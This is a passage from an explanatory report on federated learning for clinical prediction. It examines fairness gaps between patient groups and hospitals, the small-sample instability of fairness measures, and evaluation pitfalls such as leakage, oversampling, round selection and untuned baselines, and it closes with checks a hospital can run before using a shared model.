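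A model can perform equally well across hospitals but worse for some patient groups within them, and the gap is easy to overlook when the worse-served group is small. For example, if a minority makes up 10% of the sick patients at each of two hospitals, and the model detects 62% of sick minority patients and 82% of the other sick patients, its sensitivity is 80% at both hospitals.

Real gaps usually combine the two. Let s_gk be the sensitivity for group g at hospital k, and w_gk the share of that group's sick patients who attend the hospital. The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

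Σ_k (w_1k − w_2k) · s̄_k + Σ_k w̄_k · (s_1k − s_2k)

where a bar means the average over the two groups. The left sum is the part due to attendance, and the right sum is the part that arises inside hospitals.

Gaps inside hospitals can also cancel out when their data are pooled. If a model detects 90% of sick women and 70% of sick men at one hospital, and the reverse at another of the same size, it detects 80% of sick patients of each sex overall. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) calls fairness over all clients' data "global" and fairness on one client's data "local", and warns that improving one may not improve the other. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that neither guarantees the other.

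Federation could reduce the gaps inside hospitals by letting a shared model learn from the rare-group patients in every hospital's training data. In the 49 eICU hospitals that Tertulino and colleagues studied, about 175 Asian patients died. That is an average of fewer than four deaths per hospital, from which a local model can learn almost nothing.

### Three definitions of group fairness

Let Y = 1 if the patient has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 if the model raises an alert, and A be the patient's group. Three criteria are common:

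- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a, so the model is equally sensitive for all of them.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is also the same, so false alarms are equally common among patients without the outcome.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same, so the model flags the same share of every group.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, measure the departure from each criterion as the largest difference between any two groups. For equalised odds, they take the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false-alarm rate. (This is a different team from the one behind FedNova.)

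### Why fair alerts and correct risks can conflict

A model can fail these criteria even when every risk it predicts is correct. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, every patient's risk of death is either 10% or 50%, and the model predicts each risk correctly. It raises an alert for patients whose risk is 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 50% risk | 200 | 50 |
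| Patients with a 10% risk | 800 | 950 |
| Deaths | 180 | 120 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of deaths flagged | 56% | 21% |
| Share of survivors flagged | 12% | 3% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but violates all three criteria, because more patients in group 1 are at high risk. To achieve equal opportunity, a hospital could also flag 417 of group 2's lower-risk patients. But this would raise the false-alarm rate in group 2 from 3% to 45%, and patients with the same 10% risk would get different treatment depending on their group.

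Equalised odds has the opposite problem. The alert in the previous section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals. If those hospitals were two patient groups, the alert would satisfy equalised odds, yet when it fired it would be correct 47% of the time in one group and 14% in the other. This conflict is unavoidable when outcome rates differ between groups, unless the model never raises a false alarm.

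A gap therefore needs interpretation before anyone calls the model unfair. Demographic parity across age groups is a particularly odd target for predicting deaths, since older patients die more often. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making mortality predictions fairer on MIMIC-IV. It found that the conclusions can depend strongly on the measure and on how finely patients are divided, for example by ethnicity, sex and insurance together.

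### Racial gaps in intensive care

Wang and colleagues predicted death in hospital at 42 eICU hospitals and at 20 artificial clients created from MIMIC-IV with a Dirichlet split. They compared local training, FedAvg and Ditto, which gives each hospital a personal model close to the shared one. Their version of FedAvg gave all hospitals equal weight, so their results do not show what happens when large hospitals dominate the average.

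The table gives the equalised-odds gap in percentage points for predictions made after 24 hours, averaged over clients. It covers gaps within hospitals, not gaps that arise because patient groups attend different hospitals.

| Database and groups | Local | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| eICU, sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| eICU, age (over 63 or not) | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
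| MIMIC-IV, race | 54.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, sex | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, age (over 63 or not) | 13.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 |

FedAvg had smaller gaps than local training in all six rows and in all six comparisons at 48 hours. Ditto had larger gaps than FedAvg in ten of these twelve comparisons, although none of the differences at 24 hours was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that a personal model inherits some of the local model's bias because it lies between the local and shared models.

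They also examined how much each model relied on race, one of its inputs. At the hospital with the largest gap, the local model relied on race more than the other two models did. This is consistent with the local model having overfitted to a few patients, but the hospital was chosen for its extreme gap and may not be typical.

### How few deaths some groups had

Every eICU hospital in the study had more than 100 deaths, but only 15% of each hospital's data went into the test set. A hospital with just over 100 deaths therefore had about 15 for measuring sensitivity, and most of the deaths in the study were among White patients.

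In the similar group of hospitals in the Tertulino study, the test sets were larger, with a fifth of the patients, but they contained on average only 4.6 deaths of Black patients per hospital, 1.6 of Hispanic patients and 0.7 of Asian patients. When a group has a single death, the model's measured sensitivity for that group can only be 0% or 100%.

Even a fair model would appear to have large gaps under these conditions. Suppose one group has many deaths, two others have one each, and the true sensitivity is 50% for every group. The gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity is 50 points if the model predicts both of the single deaths or misses both, and 100 points if it predicts only one. The average gap is 75 points. It falls to 48 points if the true sensitivity is 20%, and to 14 if it is 5%.

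A model that raises fewer alerts can therefore look fairer just because it detects fewer deaths. This may explain part of the drop from 69.4 to 26.2 in the eICU results. Wang and colleagues don't report the cut-off for an alert or the sensitivities. But the largest difference between races in the share of patients flagged also fell, from 27 points to 6. This would happen if FedAvg flagged far fewer patients, but also if it treated the groups more equally, and the reported figures aren't enough to tell which occurred.

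The comparison by sex has more deaths in each group, but still too few to rule out chance. A typical eICU hospital in this range has about 150 deaths, or roughly 11 of each sex in a 15% test set. If the true sensitivity were 50% for both sexes, the measured gap would still average about 17 points. The observed gaps of 18.9 points for local training and 11.9 for FedAvg are therefore not clear evidence that either model was more sensitive for one sex than the other.

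The same instability can appear in much larger datasets. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, which did not use federated learning, had 53 Native American patients in its test set. For these patients, one model had a sensitivity of 87% and two others had a sensitivity of 20%. Those percentages are consistent with the first model identifying 13 of 15 patients with the outcome and the others identifying 3. The first model also flagged 92% of those without the outcome.

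### Which hospitals became less fair?

According to Wang and colleagues, personalisation narrowed the gaps between patient groups at hospitals whose local models had large gaps, at the expense of widening them at hospitals whose local models had small ones.

Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, as in the study of blood donation centres. A hospital whose local model correctly predicted the few deaths in its smallest groups by chance would have a small gap, and would probably do worse with any other model. Measuring the local gap on half of the test patients and the improvement with Ditto on the other half would avoid this, but would leave even fewer deaths in each half.

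When Wang and colleagues compared Ditto with FedAvg rather than with local training, they found no strong correlation between the original gap among a hospital's patient groups and how much the hospital benefited. Predictions may therefore have become less fair at some hospitals, but the study does not reliably show which ones.

### Compared with pooled training

A federated model could have smaller gaps between patient groups than local models but larger ones than a pooled model. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) found that bias against under-represented groups can spread from a few clients to all the others. The bias was greater than with pooled training, and they take this as a sign that the federated algorithm causes it. The biased clients unintentionally encoded their bias in a small number of the model's weights, and the shared model grew more dependent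 on attributes such as sex or race.

*Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* reports a more reassuring result for logistic regression. The federated and pooled models had nearly identical coefficients and agreed closely when evaluated by subgroup. This makes sense because a federated method that reproduces the pooled model also reproduces its gaps between patient groups. Neural networks trained with many local steps can differ more from a pooled model because of client drift.

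Tertulino and colleagues compared patient groups under two federated methods, but not under local or pooled training. The table gives the AUROC within each group and the average number of deaths in the test set.

| Group | Boston deaths | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | eICU deaths | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,031 | 0.876 | 0.887 | 934 | 0.810 | 0.816 |
| Men | 1,204 | 0.871 | 0.884 | 1,060 | 0.815 | 0.822 |
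| Under 65 | 780 | 0.894 | 0.908 | 684 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| 65 or older | 1,455 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 1,311 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| White | 1,413 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 1,545 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Black | 222 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 225 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| Hispanic | 66 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 79 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 85 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 35 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Other or unknown | 450 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 110 | 0.837 | 0.846 |

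SCAFFOLD had a higher AUROC than FedAvg overall and in every patient group. However, it hardly changed the gap between younger and older patients, which went from 0.073 to 0.071 in Boston. AUROC is often lower among older patients when age is a strong predictor, because age is less useful for telling patients apart when they are all old.

The racial differences are much less certain. With 35 deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 on a single test set. Averaging over ten splits reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but the splits reuse the same patients. SCAFFOLD's gain of 0.053 for Hispanic patients in Boston is also striking, but it is based on only 66 deaths per test set.

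AUROC within a group can miss an important kind of unfairness. If a model halved the predicted odds of death for every Black patient, the AUROC among Black patients would not change, but a cut-off applied to all patients would miss more of the Black patients who die. Checking calibration in each group would reveal this, but Tertulino and colleagues did not check it.

Small differences in overall performance can also hide larger differences between groups. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) point out that equally accurate models can differ in how fairly they treat a group, so choosing the one with the best average score may be arbitrary. Their experiments used standard benchmark data, not hospital records.

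### Falls at two German hospitals

Few studies include hospitals as unequal as those in *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (2025), which predicted patient falls. A university hospital had 931,726 patients, of whom 1.1% fell, and a geriatric hospital had 12,773, of whom 13.5% fell. Age alone does not explain the difference, because among patients aged 80 to 90, 3.0% fell at the university hospital and 14.6% at the geriatric one.

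Federated training lowered the AUROC at the university hospital from 0.926 to 0.841 and left it almost unchanged at the geriatric hospital, at 0.737 compared with 0.735. The drop is surprising because the university hospital had 98.6% of the patients. The geriatric hospital probably influenced the shared model far more than its size justified. As in the ventilator study, the cause may be the way the server combined the XGBoost trees.

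The geriatric hospital had no patients under 62, so every younger patient who fell was at the university hospital, where the model got worse. Of the patients over 60 who fell, 17% were at the geriatric hospital, so the decline did not affect them. Which hospital patients attended would therefore, on its own, make the model slightly worse for younger patients relative to older ones, but the age gaps within the university hospital could have changed in either direction.

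The study cannot show how federated training changed the gaps between patient groups, because its fairness analysis covered only the two local models. The researchers considered a model fair if the ratio between two groups' error rates was between 0.8 and 1.25. Both models passed this test for sex, but the test is lenient when a model misses most falls. For example, a model that missed 80% of the men who fell and 90% of the women would pass with a ratio of 0.89, even though it detected twice as large a share of the men (20% versus 10%).

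At the university hospital, alerts appeared less reliable for older patients. The share of alerts that were false was 27% to 45% higher for each age group between 40 and 100 than for patients aged 30 to 40. But the confidence intervals were all consistent with no difference, and the comparison group had only 316 falls among 155,611 patients.

### Training a model to be fairer

Li and colleagues tested whether a federated method designed for group fairness can narrow the gaps. Besides the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, they built one for detecting glaucoma from images of 16,681 patients at a Boston eye hospital. They divided these patients among three artificial sites of similar size, with somewhat different mixes of race, language, ethnicity and sex.

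Their method, FairLoRA, starts from an existing image-and-text model and adds a small trainable correction to its weights:

ΔW = U · S_g · V

All groups share U and V, but each group g has its own S_g, which controls how strongly each part of the correction applies. The server averages S_g separately for each group, so the values from larger groups do not outweigh those from a small group.

The table compares FairLoRA with PromptFL, a simpler federated method that adjusts only the text input. The first two result columns are for 3D eye scans at one of the artificial sites, and the last two are for the chest X-rays from Boston. ES-AUC is the overall AUROC divided by (1 + the sum of the absolute differences between each group's AUROC and the overall AUROC).

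| | Eye, PromptFL | Eye, FairLoRA | Chest, PromptFL | Chest, FairLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.783 | 0.828 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| AUROC, Asian patients | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| AUROC, Black patients | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| AUROC, White patients | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.856 |
| ES-AUC | 0.689 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.812 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 15.1 points | 17.2 points | 21.1 points | 6.4 points |

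On the chest X-rays, FairLoRA greatly narrowed the gaps. The AUROC difference between Black and White patients fell from 0.108 to 0.033. On the eye scans, it improved results for all three groups but left the differences between them almost unchanged. ES-AUC still rose by 0.040 because overall AUROC rose, so a higher ES-AUC does not necessarily mean a smaller gap.

Li and colleagues also compared federated with local training, but only for FairLoRA on 2D eye images. Federation raised the overall and group AUROCs by an average of 1 to 3 points, which does not by itself show that the gaps narrowed.

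These benchmarks cannot isolate the effects of label skew or quantity skew, because the two chest sites had 10,000 images each and the same disease prevalence, and the eye sites were similar in size. The benchmarks do show that large gaps can exist without such differences between sites, so correcting for size and prevalence will not necessarily remove racial gaps.

Some of the groups were also tiny. Only 1.6% of the eye patients preferred Spanish, and at one site the AUROC for them was exactly 0.875 with three different methods and did not vary between runs. An AUROC can take only a few values when there are few pairs of patients to rank. A value of 0.875 would fit 21 correctly ranked pairs out of 24, which could come from four patients with glaucoma and six without.

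FairLoRA uses each patient's group. When Li and colleagues replaced this information with the overall population mix, the AUROC fell by only 0.005, so the method can still work where hospitals do not record race. A broader concern is that FairLoRA gives groups their own parameters. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, warns that separate models for racial groups can misrepresent people who do not fit one category. They can also reinforce the false idea that differences in outcomes are biological.

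Other methods add fairness to the training objective. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* reports smaller gaps between demographic groups in outlining structures on X-rays, with both pooled and federated training. Narrowing the gaps can lower accuracy. In an experiment in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), the gap within clients fell from 0.287 to 0.019 and the overall gap from 0.215 to 0.015, while average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.3%.

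## How far can published comparisons be trusted?

The finding that federated models score close to pooled ones is fairly reliable, but published rankings of federated methods are much less so. Tertulino and colleagues varied how they prepared the data and chose the final model, and this often changed the results more than switching methods did. The table gives the changes in AUROC.

| | 12 Boston care units | 49 eICU hospitals |
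|---|---|---|
| Range between best and worst of seven methods | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Adding counts of discharge codes | +0.038 | not tested |
| Oversampling deaths at each client | −0.051 on average, −0.074 at worst | −0.019 on average |
| Reporting the last round, not the best one | −0.084 for FedAvg, −0.070 for FedProx, under 0.013 for the rest | negligible |

Of these three choices, only oversampling had a larger effect than the choice of method in both federations. The claim in the paper's title, that protocol choices matter more than the algorithm, therefore fits the Boston care units better than the separate hospitals.

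### Codes from the future

Hospitals assign diagnosis and procedure codes at the end of a stay. The number of codes is a convenient summary of how ill a patient was, but it also reflects what happened after the first day. A patient who deteriorates on day five collects codes for the complications and the procedures that treat them. A model that doctors use 24 hours into a stay to predict death cannot have this information, so including the number of codes in its training or test data is a mistake, which researchers call leakage.

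Tertulino and colleagues added the numbers of diagnosis and procedure codes to a tree-based model trained on pooled Boston data. Its AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.925, so the model wrongly ranked a third fewer pairs of patients. With only the two counts and no laboratory tests, the AUROC was 0.834. The team did not repeat the test with federated models or at the 49 hospitals, so it is unknown whether this leakage changes how the methods rank. It does make scores hard to compare between studies that used different variables.

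### Artificial deaths

The oversampling method, SMOTE, invents patients who died. It takes a real death x_i and a similar one x_j from the same client, and places a new patient at a random point between them:

x_new = x_i + u · (x_j − x_i), with u between 0 and 1

A second step, called Tomek, removes pairs of patients who are each other's nearest neighbour but had opposite outcomes.

One Boston client, the Discharge Lounge, had 119 real deaths in its training data and received about 34,000 artificial ones, almost 290 for each real death. The artificial patients add no new information about who dies, so the model overfits to the quirks of those 119 people. Tertulino and colleagues suggest that averaging then spreads these quirks to the shared model.

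That cannot be the whole explanation, because oversampling also harmed the pooled model. Its AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.838 in Boston and from 0.818 to 0.769 on eICU. The federated methods lost much less on eICU, 0.019 on average. A study that used oversampling for every model would therefore report that the average federated method beats pooling by about 0.025 on eICU, although it trails by 0.005 without oversampling.

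In Boston, oversampling would instead exaggerate the differences between methods. SCAFFOLD lost only 0.012 and FedCluster lost 0.074, so the gap between them would grow from 0.019 to about 0.08.

Using SMOTE at each client seems to be uncommon. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023), a review of 89 papers that proposed new methods, found it in two of them. But only four of the 89 dealt with rare outcomes in any way.

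### The same care units under two protocols

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025), one of the studies that did oversample, has the same lead researcher as the later study. It used the five largest Boston care units, included the discharge-code counts and applied SMOTE at each client. The later study also ran its methods on the five largest units, but without the counts or SMOTE.

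| Method | AUROC, earlier protocol | AUROC, later protocol |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.857 | 0.882 |
| FedProx | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| FedAdam | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| FedCluster | 0.873 | 0.875 |

FedProx's lead over FedAvg shrank from 0.040 in the earlier study to 0.003 in the later one, where FedAdagrad narrowly overtook FedProx. The earlier study gave readers a good reason to choose FedProx, which almost disappeared in the later results. Tuning and other details also changed between the studies, so the table does not show which change was responsible.

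In the earlier study, the pooled model also scored higher than FedProx, at 0.929, a gap of 0.032. But only the federated models used oversampling (SMOTE), so the damage from SMOTE probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Which round to report

In Boston, FedAvg's performance on the validation patients peaked at around round 7 and then declined steadily. Its test AUROC was 0.874 for the model from the best validation round and about 0.790 for the model from round 50, the last. SCAFFOLD peaked at around round 41 and stayed close to its maximum. If the researchers had reported last-round results, SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg would have been more than 0.08 instead of 0.012.

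Tertulino and colleagues attribute the decline to client drift. Ordinary overfitting may also have contributed, since each care unit had made 150 passes through its own records by round 50. Early stopping protected the pooled model against this by ending training after five passes without improvement in the validation error.

At the 49 hospitals, the choice of round made almost no difference, and the best rounds were between 42 and 50. This may be because training did not run long enough for the decline to start. The largest of these hospitals took only about 1,200 training steps over the whole run, fewer than the Boston emergency department took in a single round.

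A real federation may also have no single training round that produces a model suited to every site. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes training across three sites with software that kept only the last round's model. Additional rounds improved results at some sites and worsened them at others.

### Nine earlier studies

Tertulino and colleagues also list how nine earlier studies of patient records evaluated their models. Most had at least one weakness that can create an apparent difference between methods or hide a real one.

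**Untuned methods.** Only three of the nine report tuning any settings. This matters a great deal for SCAFFOLD, whose AUROC on eICU rose by 0.023 when Tertulino and colleagues replaced a common default with tuned values. With the default it would have scored about 0.796 and come last of the seven methods instead of first. (They measured this on one split of the patients, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

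Four of the nine comparisons relied on one split or one run. On eICU, a method's AUROC varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.005, but FedProx led FedAvg by only 0.002. If researchers tested each method once, on different splits, FedAvg would come out ahead about two times in five. Testing both on the same split makes the comparison much more reliable, and FedProx then came second in all ten splits. In Boston, however, the second-place method varied even when methods were tested on the same splits. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* is unusual in warning that its own differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

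**Different stopping rules.** *Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* compared the last federated round with the best pooled epoch. Dang and colleagues reasonably used the last round because a server in a real federation has no shared validation set. But in Boston the same rule would have widened FedAvg's gap to the pooled model from 0.014 to almost 0.10. The hospitals in Dang's study trained for 30 rounds of ten passes each, which is long enough to overfit, but their best federated model scored only 0.012 below the pooled one, so the rule probably did little harm there.

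Kerkouche and colleagues, who used records from 314 American hospitals, reported the training round that scored best on the test patients, which inflates the result. If a model had a true AUROC of 0.80 in each of 50 rounds, and independent chance errors typically moved each measurement by 0.01, the best round would score about 0.82. The real inflation is smaller because successive rounds produce similar models and the test patients stay the same. It still favours methods whose scores vary more between rounds, and it can hide a loss from federation if the pooled model's score is not selected the same way.

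None of the nine comparisons reported calibration. AUROC alone cannot distinguish a model that overestimates risk from a well-calibrated one if both rank patients equally well.

### Limits of the Tertulino study

The study that exposes these problems also tuned its methods unequally. It tried 12 or 14 combinations of settings for SCAFFOLD, six for each of the adaptive server methods, four for FedProx, three for FedCluster and one for FedAvg. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will work well, but also that one will look good only by chance.

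The control described earlier, in which FedAvg had a tuned step size, removes much of this concern when comparing SCAFFOLD with FedAvg. The concern remains for the adaptive methods and FedCluster, which might have come closer to SCAFFOLD with a wider search. Tertulino and colleagues tuned every method on one of the ten splits, but SCAFFOLD also performed best on the other nine.

The same validation patients were used to tune the methods, choose the training round and recalibrate the risks, so the validation results may be slightly too good. The test patients were not used in any of these steps.

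The narrow confidence intervals also need careful interpretation. The ten splits reshuffle the same patients from the same hospitals, so the intervals describe how the results would vary if someone repeated the study on these two databases. They give little information about results in a different group of hospitals, and even less if those hospitals are outside the United States.

### Splitting one hospital at random

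Two of the nine studies randomly divided MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, into clients. Lee and Shin used three clients, and Mondrejevski and colleagues used between two and eight. Both teams found that federated models performed almost as well as pooled ones.

This result is close to guaranteed. Random division gives every client the same distribution of patients, P_k(x, y) = P(x, y), so the clients' optimal models differ only by chance and client drift causes little error when the models are averaged. With 10,000 stays per client and an overall mortality of 10%, about 95% of clients would have a mortality between 9.4% and 10.6%. Across the 49 real hospitals, mortality ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%. Random clients also share the same laboratory, staff and coding habits. Such an experiment can show that the software works, but not how well a model performs across separate hospitals.

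Dividing a hospital by care unit produces clients whose patients really differ, although some of the Boston clients, such as the Discharge Lounge, are administrative locations rather than clinical units. Dirichlet partitions control how unevenly diagnoses are spread across clients but leave out most other differences. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how researchers simulate federations, warns that such simplifications can make models look more accurate and more stable than they would be in use. Simulations often omit clients that drop out and patient populations that change over time.

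It is better to keep each hospital's records together, as *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) recommends, but this doesn't guarantee a realistic comparison. The paper assigns whole institutions to clients of roughly equal size, which keeps the data from each institution's scanners and patients together but removes the differences in dataset size that a real federation would have.

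### The mortality meta-analysis

Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, combined nine studies published up to June 2024, with 1.4 million participants. The average AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) for federated models and 0.82 (0.77 to 0.86) for pooled models.

The difference of 0.01 agrees with the better individual studies, but the confidence intervals are a poor guide to its certainty because Tahir and colleagues averaged the federated and pooled scores separately. Suppose the federated and pooled scores are 0.70 and 0.72 in one study, and 0.90 and 0.92 in another. The two averages would have wide, overlapping intervals, even though pooling was better by exactly 0.02 in both studies. Averaging the difference within each study would have compared the two methods more directly.

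The studies' results also varied a lot. I², the share of this variation beyond what chance would produce, was 78% for the federated models and 72% for the pooled ones. This is unsurprising because the studies covered intensive care, emergency departments, COVID-19 and surgery, and predicted death over periods of one to 30 days.

Tahir and colleagues rated four of the nine studies at high risk of bias, most often because they did not explain how they handled missing data. None reported calibration, and all tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. At least three created all their clients from a single hospital's records, which makes a small gap likely.

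According to the meta-analysis, federated models beat pooled ones in four of the nine studies. The pooled models had access to the same records, so chance or poor tuning of the pooled models is a more likely explanation than a real benefit from keeping the data separate. Three of the nine studies are also in the Tertulino list, so the meta-analysis is only partly independent of that list.

### How many federations are real?

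*Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found that only 25 of 772 studies (3.2%) were real deployments, with models trained across separate institutions. These deployments generally performed almost as well as pooled training. However, this result can come only from federations that pooled at least some data, because hospitals that cannot share records have no pooled model to compare with.

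Santos and Keane (2026) want every abstract to rate how real the federation was on a scale from 0 to 5, as set out in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*. Level 1 is a single dataset split artificially. Level 2 is a federation simulated with data gathered from several sites into one place, as with the 49 eICU hospitals. Level 3 requires separate institutions to keep their data and train locally, and the top two levels add standardised data and automation.

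The scale would prevent some misunderstandings, but it measures how close a study is to routine use, not how good its evidence is. Only a study with all the records in one place can measure exactly how much federation reduces accuracy, so a careful level 2 study may reveal more about accuracy than a level 3 study with a weak comparison model.

A cancer-imaging review shows why it would help to label artificial institutions more clearly. In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Shi, Li and Cai (2026) describe an experiment in which the overlap between the model's tumour outlines and experts' outlines rose from 0.87 to 0.89 as the number of "institutions" grew from 50 to 100. They take this as evidence that federated learning suits large collaborations. But they also say the scans came from a public collection supplied by 13 institutions, so most of the 100 must have been artificial.

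Evidence on individual hospitals is limited. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies, nine of which used real multi-site data. Six tested the model at a hospital left out of training or on an external group of patients, two fully reported calibration, and none formally compared patient groups. The reviewers judged 18 of the 22 to be at high risk of bias.

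Only one of those 22 studies tested its model on later patients, which is how a hospital would use it. That study covered emergency departments at two Korean hospitals. Its main reported AUROC was lower for the federated model (0.896) than for the local one (0.910), although the result varied by hospital and outcome.

Even when a study reports results for each site, its conclusion can depend on which comparison it emphasises. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* includes a supplementary experiment with 33 clinics. At the participating clinics, the federated model had an average AUROC of 0.617, compared with 0.535 for local models, but the gains varied from clinic to clinic. At clinics outside the federation, the federated approach scored 0.550, well below the pooled model's 0.656.

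## What should be checked before a hospital uses the model?

A hospital should test the model on its own recent patients, at the alert threshold its doctors will use, and compare it with the best model it could have without the federation. Small hospitals have too few cases to answer every question this way, so they also need results from other hospitals. The checks below start with those that take the least work, so that a hospital can reject a model with an obvious problem early.

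### Count cases and compare definitions

The federation should list, for each hospital, the number of patients, the number with the outcome, the outcome rate and the dates covered. The number with the outcome limits how well a hospital can train a model and how precisely it can test one. The outcome rate helps identify the hospitals where a shared model's predicted risks are most likely to be wrong. With the same counts for each patient group, a hospital can tell in advance which comparisons will have too few cases to be informative.

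The list should also state who the patients are. Kazlouski and colleagues collected 14 prostate cancer datasets that all had the variables their model needed, but they left out two, even though the software would have trained on both without an error message. The Turkish dataset contained only men with one particular MRI score, and the Finnish one contained only men already diagnosed with low-risk cancer.

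Hospitals may also record the same outcome in different ways. In the antibiotic study by Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, laboratories had not tested every antibiotic, and rules filled in some of the missing results. These rules supplied between 7% and 21% of the results, depending on the centre.

Every input has to exist when the model makes its prediction. At Stanford, 54% of culture orders in that study at first appeared to follow an antibiotic given on the same day. But the records gave dates without times, so the antibiotic might have been given after the order. The researchers removed same-day records at all four centres.

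### Compare the model with the alternatives

The most important comparison is between the shared model and a good local model. A local model can use every variable the hospital records, including those a shared model has to leave out because other hospitals lack them. In the antibiotic study, one of the four centres had no vital signs, so none of the shared models used them, although local models at the other three could have. In the 49-hospital mortality study, adding physiological variables improved the AUROC far more than changing the federated method did.

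Other useful comparisons are with a simple logistic regression, the score the hospital's doctors already use, and the federation's model trained without the hospital's data. If adding the hospital's data doesn't improve on that last model, the hospital can avoid the work of taking part.

All the models should predict for the same test patients, because this makes the difference between them more precise. Suppose two models each have an AUROC with a standard error of 0.054, which is typical with 25 deaths, and their chance errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is

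√(0.054² + 0.054² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.054²) = 0.034

The 95% interval for the difference between the models extends about 0.07 in either direction, or 0.15 if the models are tested on separate patients. Even with the same patients, a hospital with 25 deaths cannot detect a gain or loss of 0.03, so finding no significant difference does not show that the models are equally good.

### Test on hospitals left out of training

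A hospital that did not help train the model needs to know how well such a model performs at new hospitals. Leave-one-hospital-out validation, which the Dutch heart-valve study used, estimates this by training a model on all the hospitals but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating the process for each hospital. The federation has to exclude the test hospital's data from every other step, including tuning, choosing the training round and recalibrating, or those data will influence the model indirectly. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind. They chose between versions of their shared model by the average AUROC at one hospital system, Mass General Brigham, so the chosen version's result there is probably slightly too high.

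Each repetition produces a slightly different model, and hospitals will use none of them, so the test assesses the training procedure rather than the finished model. It also takes a lot of computation, since a federation of 20 hospitals has to complete 20 full training runs. Leaving out several hospitals at a time would reduce the number of runs, but each model would then learn from fewer hospitals.

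Kazlouski and colleagues extend leave-one-hospital-out validation to hospitals that are deciding whether to join a federation. They add n of the test hospital's own patients to the training data and test the model on other patients from the same hospital, so n = 0 is the ordinary method. Raising n shows how much the hospital would gain by contributing data. Comparing the result with a local model trained on the same n patients shows whether the hospital should train alone.

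### Test on later patients

A random split mixes patients from the same period in the training and test data, but a hospital will use the model on future patients. Treatments, coding and laboratory equipment may have changed by then. In 21 comparisons, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that training on earlier patients and testing on later ones lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, compared with a random split. That is at least twice the usual loss from training a neural network on patient records by federated learning instead of pooling. (Their models were not federated and predicted a different outcome, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

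A new hospital would learn most from combining the two tests. The federation would train the model on earlier patients at the other hospitals and test it on later patients at a hospital left out of training.

### Report errors for each hospital

For each hospital and each patient group, the federation should report AUROC, calibration, and the numbers of correct and false alarms at the threshold doctors will use. It should include the number of cases beside each result. Ellrott and colleagues warn that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, and an average can hide them.

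The worst hospital's result should appear next to the average, with its own confidence interval. Suppose 20 hospitals all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each has 25 deaths in its test data. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured values would average about 0.70. A low score is a reason to investigate a hospital, and it is stronger evidence of a real problem if the model also performs badly on later patients there.

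The threshold must be chosen using different patients from those used to test it. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the same test results to choose and evaluate their thresholds, so they present them as exploratory. They looked for thresholds above which at least 95% of infections were susceptible to a drug, so that doctors could safely choose a narrower treatment. For three of their 23 models, more than 95% of all the infections were susceptible, so doctors could have met the target without a model by giving everyone the drug.

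### Is the alert worth having?

Net benefit measures whether an alert does more good than harm, given how many false alarms doctors would accept for each correct one. If they want an alert whenever the risk is at least p_t, then

net benefit = [correct alarms − false alarms × p_t/(1 − p_t)] / number of patients

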